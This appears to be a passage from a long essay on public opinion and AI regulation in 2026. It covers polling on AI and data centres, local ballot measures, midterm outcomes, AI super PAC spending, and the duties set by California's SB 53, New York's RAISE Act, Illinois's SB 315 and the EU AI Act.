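The comparison between AI companies and chemical firms has limits. Chemical firms mostly made familiar products with known hazards, and caution reduced a firm's profits but seldom threatened its survival. An AI company that waits six months may fall behind permanently, so it has a stronger temptation to break a promise. AI also has far fewer leading firms, which should make it easier for them to watch each other. A single AI failure could do much more damage than a leak at a chemical plant, and if it did, a good average safety record would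 offer little reassurance.

In 1986, after Bhopal, Congress required American plants to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they had joined any programme. Without that law, economists could not have compared what Responsible Care members promised with what they emitted. Researchers studying the White House commitments had only what the AI companies chose to publish.

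## Whether public distrust turns into votes and laws

Alarm over Bhopal helped to produce a reporting law in under two years, but most public worries never lead to a law. People have to care enough about an issue to change their vote, join a campaign or attend a council meeting. Candidates also have to differ on the issue, or voters cannot choose stricter rules. Somebody then has to draft a bill, find sponsors and defend it through months of negotiation, usually against companies that can afford more lobbyists.

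By the autumn of 2026 Americans held strong opinions on AI, but those opinions did not clearly favour either party. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the survey's main figures: 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% wanted it faster. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same about promoting innovation.

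About four in ten respondents trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. The rest were divided between the two parties. Even among respondents who identified with a party, only about half thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, so Democrats could gain from discontent without persuading voters that they would do better.

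### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Estimates of the share of Americans who had AI in mind when they voted on November 3 range from 1% to 56%. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares surveys by NBC News, the Associated Press and the polling firm TrueDot. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) adds a result from Cygnal, a Republican pollster.

| Survey | What people said about AI or data centres | Share |
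|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | A crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | Crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot | The most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% |

NBC let people name as many major factors as they liked, and many named nearly everything, with 90% naming government corruption and 89% the cost of living. TrueDot had the opposite problem because it asked for a single issue. A voter furious about an electricity bill she blames on a data centre would probably answer "the cost of living" and not be counted among those concerned about AI.

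TrueDot also tested the effect of question wording by randomly splitting its 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said they had. Many people evidently say an issue influenced them when the question assumes that it did. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in data centres looking unimportant, but the random split would show the effect of the wording regardless of who paid.

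The economy was a much bigger issue. About four in ten voters called it the most important one facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The questions in the table were about data centres or AI in general, not about safety frameworks or who should decide whether to release a model.

### Local votes against data centres

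A vote against a data centre is stronger evidence of opposition than a poll answer, because the town may give up jobs, investment and tax revenue. Lundry counted 47 local measures in ten states that November, and supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Mills counted 40 wins in 41 measures, presumably because of a narrower definition of a data-centre measure. Ohio alone had 21 measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists Ohio towns that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, such as Defiance and Sunbury, and others that banned them altogether, such as Granville and Urbana.

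Some people voted even when little was at stake. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents gathered signatures against their city council's decision to rezone about 546 acres for a data centre. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning.

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at a Newsweek event that votes in the places that restricted data centres showed little partisan difference. This is unusual for an issue that had featured in so many campaigns, and it suggests that a legislator from either party could support restrictions without much fear of local voters.

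The near-unanimous score still exaggerates national feeling. Towns hold such votes when residents have organised or a developer has arrived, so the results leave out places where people welcome data centres or have never thought about them. The 260,000 votes are equal to about a quarter of one percent of the roughly 110 million Americans who voted in a recent midterm. They came from fewer than 260,000 people, because Wilmington's voters could each vote on four measures.

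Opposition to data centres also rises when they are closer to home. When Stockton University asked people in New Jersey about data centres across the country, 40% were in favour and 40% were opposed. Opposition rose to 52% for data centres in their own state and 65% for those in their own town. Similarly, ballot measures against a specific project averaged 79% support, while measures on general planning procedure, which never mentioned data centres, averaged 51%.

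Much of this opposition may not concern AI companies' right to make decisions. The most common worry in TrueDot's survey was higher electricity bills, at 23%, compared with 15% for harm from AI. In focus groups that Cygnal's founder described, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to watch them. These comments suggest more distrust of the industry than complaints about bills do, but they are very different from objecting to Anthropic writing Claude's constitution.

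There is better evidence that people resented having no say. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who mentioned the facilities themselves. But that complaint is about elected government. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overruled their council, and voters in Ashville, in the same state, overturned their village's agreement with a developer. People who feel ignored by a council would not necessarily be satisfied if a federal agency took over decisions from OpenAI.

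Opposition also softens when people can choose rules instead of a ban. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. When the data centre came with mandatory safeguards, 38% chose the ban and 47% preferred the data centre.

The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and worker protection, but not electricity prices or water. The drop therefore suggests that some opponents care about how companies develop AI. However, almost any list of safeguards makes a data centre sound better. A pollster could learn more by asking about a data centre with guaranteed electricity prices and no rules on AI, and comparing the two drops.

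Local ballots rarely let voters choose between banning data centres and allowing them with conditions. The closest example was in Perry, Ohio, where 87% voted to make developers of very large data centres post a bond before getting a tax break. The alternative on the ballot was no such condition, so the result does not show that these voters would have rejected a ban.

### Whether the issue changed who won

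Several Democrats who campaigned against data centres won important races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) cites their wins in the governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Republicans had held the office for many years. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports that the new Texas governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a halt to new data centres until the legislature could restrict them. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wanted to end a sales-tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points.

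CBS News (2026) found that Ohioans who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Brown. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents nationally backed Democrats. One would expect both results even if data centres changed no votes. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a nearby data centre. At those rates, a group of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans would include about 44 Democratic and 31 Republican opponents. If everyone voted for their own party, Democratic candidates would win 58% of the opponents' votes. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre but predominantly voted Republican anyway.

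Brown won by five points. If 3% of Ohio voters cared about data centres above all, as in TrueDot's national survey, at least five in six of them would have had to switch from Husted to Brown for the issue to decide the race. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so even if all of them had switched, the margin would have moved by only six points. The share could well have been higher in Ohio, where data centres were a prominent campaign issue, but Brown also led heavily among people who thought the economy was bad.

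Climate Power, a campaign group, said an exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). The group has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it may be right. The result is also consistent with the AP-NORC survey, since people can prefer one party on data centres while trusting neither on AI. However, the advantage doesn't show how many votes Democrats won because of the issue.

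Politicians may respond to public opinion before voters punish anyone. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, noted that Republican Governor Greg Abbott of Texas and Democratic Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo had not seen their private polling, so their motive is a guess, but if both were reacting to voters, distrust affected policy without deciding either election.

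### Money on both sides

Most AI money in the elections went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. They spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The larger of two super PAC networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors.

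The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. People who made their fortunes in AI were therefore funding both sides of the argument over how strictly to regulate AI companies. Voters who thought no AI company should have the power to make major decisions about advanced AI had no comparable sponsor.

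The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. (Sledge gives a combined total of $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of these figures.) Bores lost even though Public First outspent Leading the Future in this race. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters opposed regulation.

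After that the industry became cautious. By late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The observers Sledge interviewed took this as a sign that the industry knew how unpopular it was. Leading the Future's biggest bet on such a race was the $4.8 million its committees spent on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

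Totals of wins and losses are weak evidence of whether he was right. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why with the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network on which AI donors modelled their own. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate is impressive, but its candidates would have won most of those races without its spending. The AI networks' defeats are just as hard to interpret. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, whatever the network's view of regulation, so a bad year for Republicans explains those results better than AI does.

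### How firm is support for public ownership?

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed going much further than regulation by making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. In June, Verasight asked Americans about a bill that would do this. A random half of the respondents read a version that did not name Sanders, and 69% of them supported the bill, including 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans. Among those who read a version that named him, support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans.

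The overall five-point drop may be chance. Verasight surveyed 1,690 people, with a margin of error of 2.8 points for the full sample, about 4 for each half, and about 5.6 for the difference between the halves. The 11-point drop among Republicans is more likely to be real, because the margin for that comparison would be about 10 points if Republicans made up 30% of the sample.

Adding a name to the question is also a mild test of support compared with a campaign against a real bill. Opponents would have tens of millions of dollars to spend on arguing that the bill confiscates private property, cuts the value of people's pensions and scares investors away. The question also offered no alternative proposal. Support for banning a data centre fell by 19 points when voters could choose safeguards instead, and support for taking half the stock might fall as much if people could choose a tax on AI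 profits. The result shows that most Americans are not put off by the idea, but they may not vote for a candidate because of it.

It is also unclear whether supporters of a public fund want control, because respondents would have given the same answer whether they wanted a share of the money or a say over dangerous models. A fund could pay everyone a dividend and leave the decisions to the present managers. At Anthropic, the co-founders' special share would still outvote a fund that held half of the ordinary stock, unless the law also changed the voting rules.

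### What the new laws require

Four laws have made some of the companies' voluntary practices mandatory. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and the texts of the Californian and European laws.

| Law | In force | Main duties of leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
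| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft and report serious incidents |

Companies had already promised most of this at the Seoul summit or to the White House, but governments can now punish a company that fails to do it.

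California's law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks but lets them decide what those frameworks say. A developer that breaks its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of an important change. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, and nothing in the law prevented it from doing so.

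The maximum fines under the California and New York laws are small relative to large developers' revenue. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

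California also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a company used less computing to build a model just as dangerous to the public, some of the rules would not apply to that model.

The laws still leave much for companies to decide. No state prescribes what a document such as Claude's constitution should contain. In California and New York, a company still sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk and does not need anyone's permission to release a model. An Illinois auditor will visit every year, but a company may release several models between visits. The European Commission can go further and restrict or withdraw a model already on the market, but even in the EU a company normally judges first whether its model is safe enough to sell.

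### Federal law

Congress has not imposed comparable duties nationwide. Under the June 2026 executive order, labs give officials early access voluntarily. The export controls that took Fable 5 offline that month exist to keep technology from foreigners, and they set no general safety standard.

Federal politicians have argued more about blocking state AI laws than about replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to obey these laws unless a judge or Congress blocks them.

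In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, only 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, and only 20% of Republicans did. Half wanted states to act until Congress passed federal rules, and another 20% wanted states to keep their own rules indefinitely. The near-unanimous Senate vote matched these voters' views, but senators had other reasons for it, including state governments' reluctance to lose power.

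### Opinion, incidents and lobbying

California's AI law, SB 53, owes more to what companies would accept than to any change in public opinion. OpenAI, Google, Meta and others opposed SB 1047, a tougher bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which focuses on disclosure and had Anthropic's endorsement. Californians had not become less worried in the meantime, and no AI disaster had occurred. Public concern may explain why legislators tried again, but not why the weaker bill succeeded. Companies' voluntary frameworks may also have made a milder law seem sufficient.

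Lobbying had a clearer effect in New York. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies campaigned against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Leading the Future's spending against Bores came months later, too late to weaken the bill, though it may have been meant to warn legislators elsewhere.

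Illinois offers the strongest evidence that lobbying doesn't always decide the outcome, because its law requires audits that go beyond what California and New York require. The governor signed it in July 2026, after the disputes over Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Those disputes may have helped, but legislators had done most of their work before the worst of that summer's break-ins by AI agents became public. The audits may also have become easier to defend once California and New York had passed the law's other requirements.

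The timing of the EU's AI Act does not match an election or an accident. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT showed in late 2022 what such models could do. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the developers of these models should regulate themselves, because the three governments wanted to protect their own start-ups. They failed, but the final Act allowed companies to comply through a code of practice that the industry helped to shape.

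Verasight's June survey found that 89% of Americans wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% wanted independent reviews of those systems, and 81% wanted the government to be able to block a release that posed a risk. These proposals have fared unequally in state law despite similar support, which suggests that public opinion did not decide the content of the laws. Three states have passed disclosure rules, but only Illinois requires a yearly audit, and neither California nor New York gave the government power to block releases.

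That order matches how much each rule would cost the companies, which suggests that lobbying explains it. But it also matches how much each rule would require of a government. Requiring companies to publish a document takes few officials, while blocking a release takes people who can test a frontier model and a politician who will accept the blame if they are wrong. The European Union's power to withdraw a model fits either explanation, since the EU has few leading labs of its own to lobby against it and a dedicated AI Office to enforce it.
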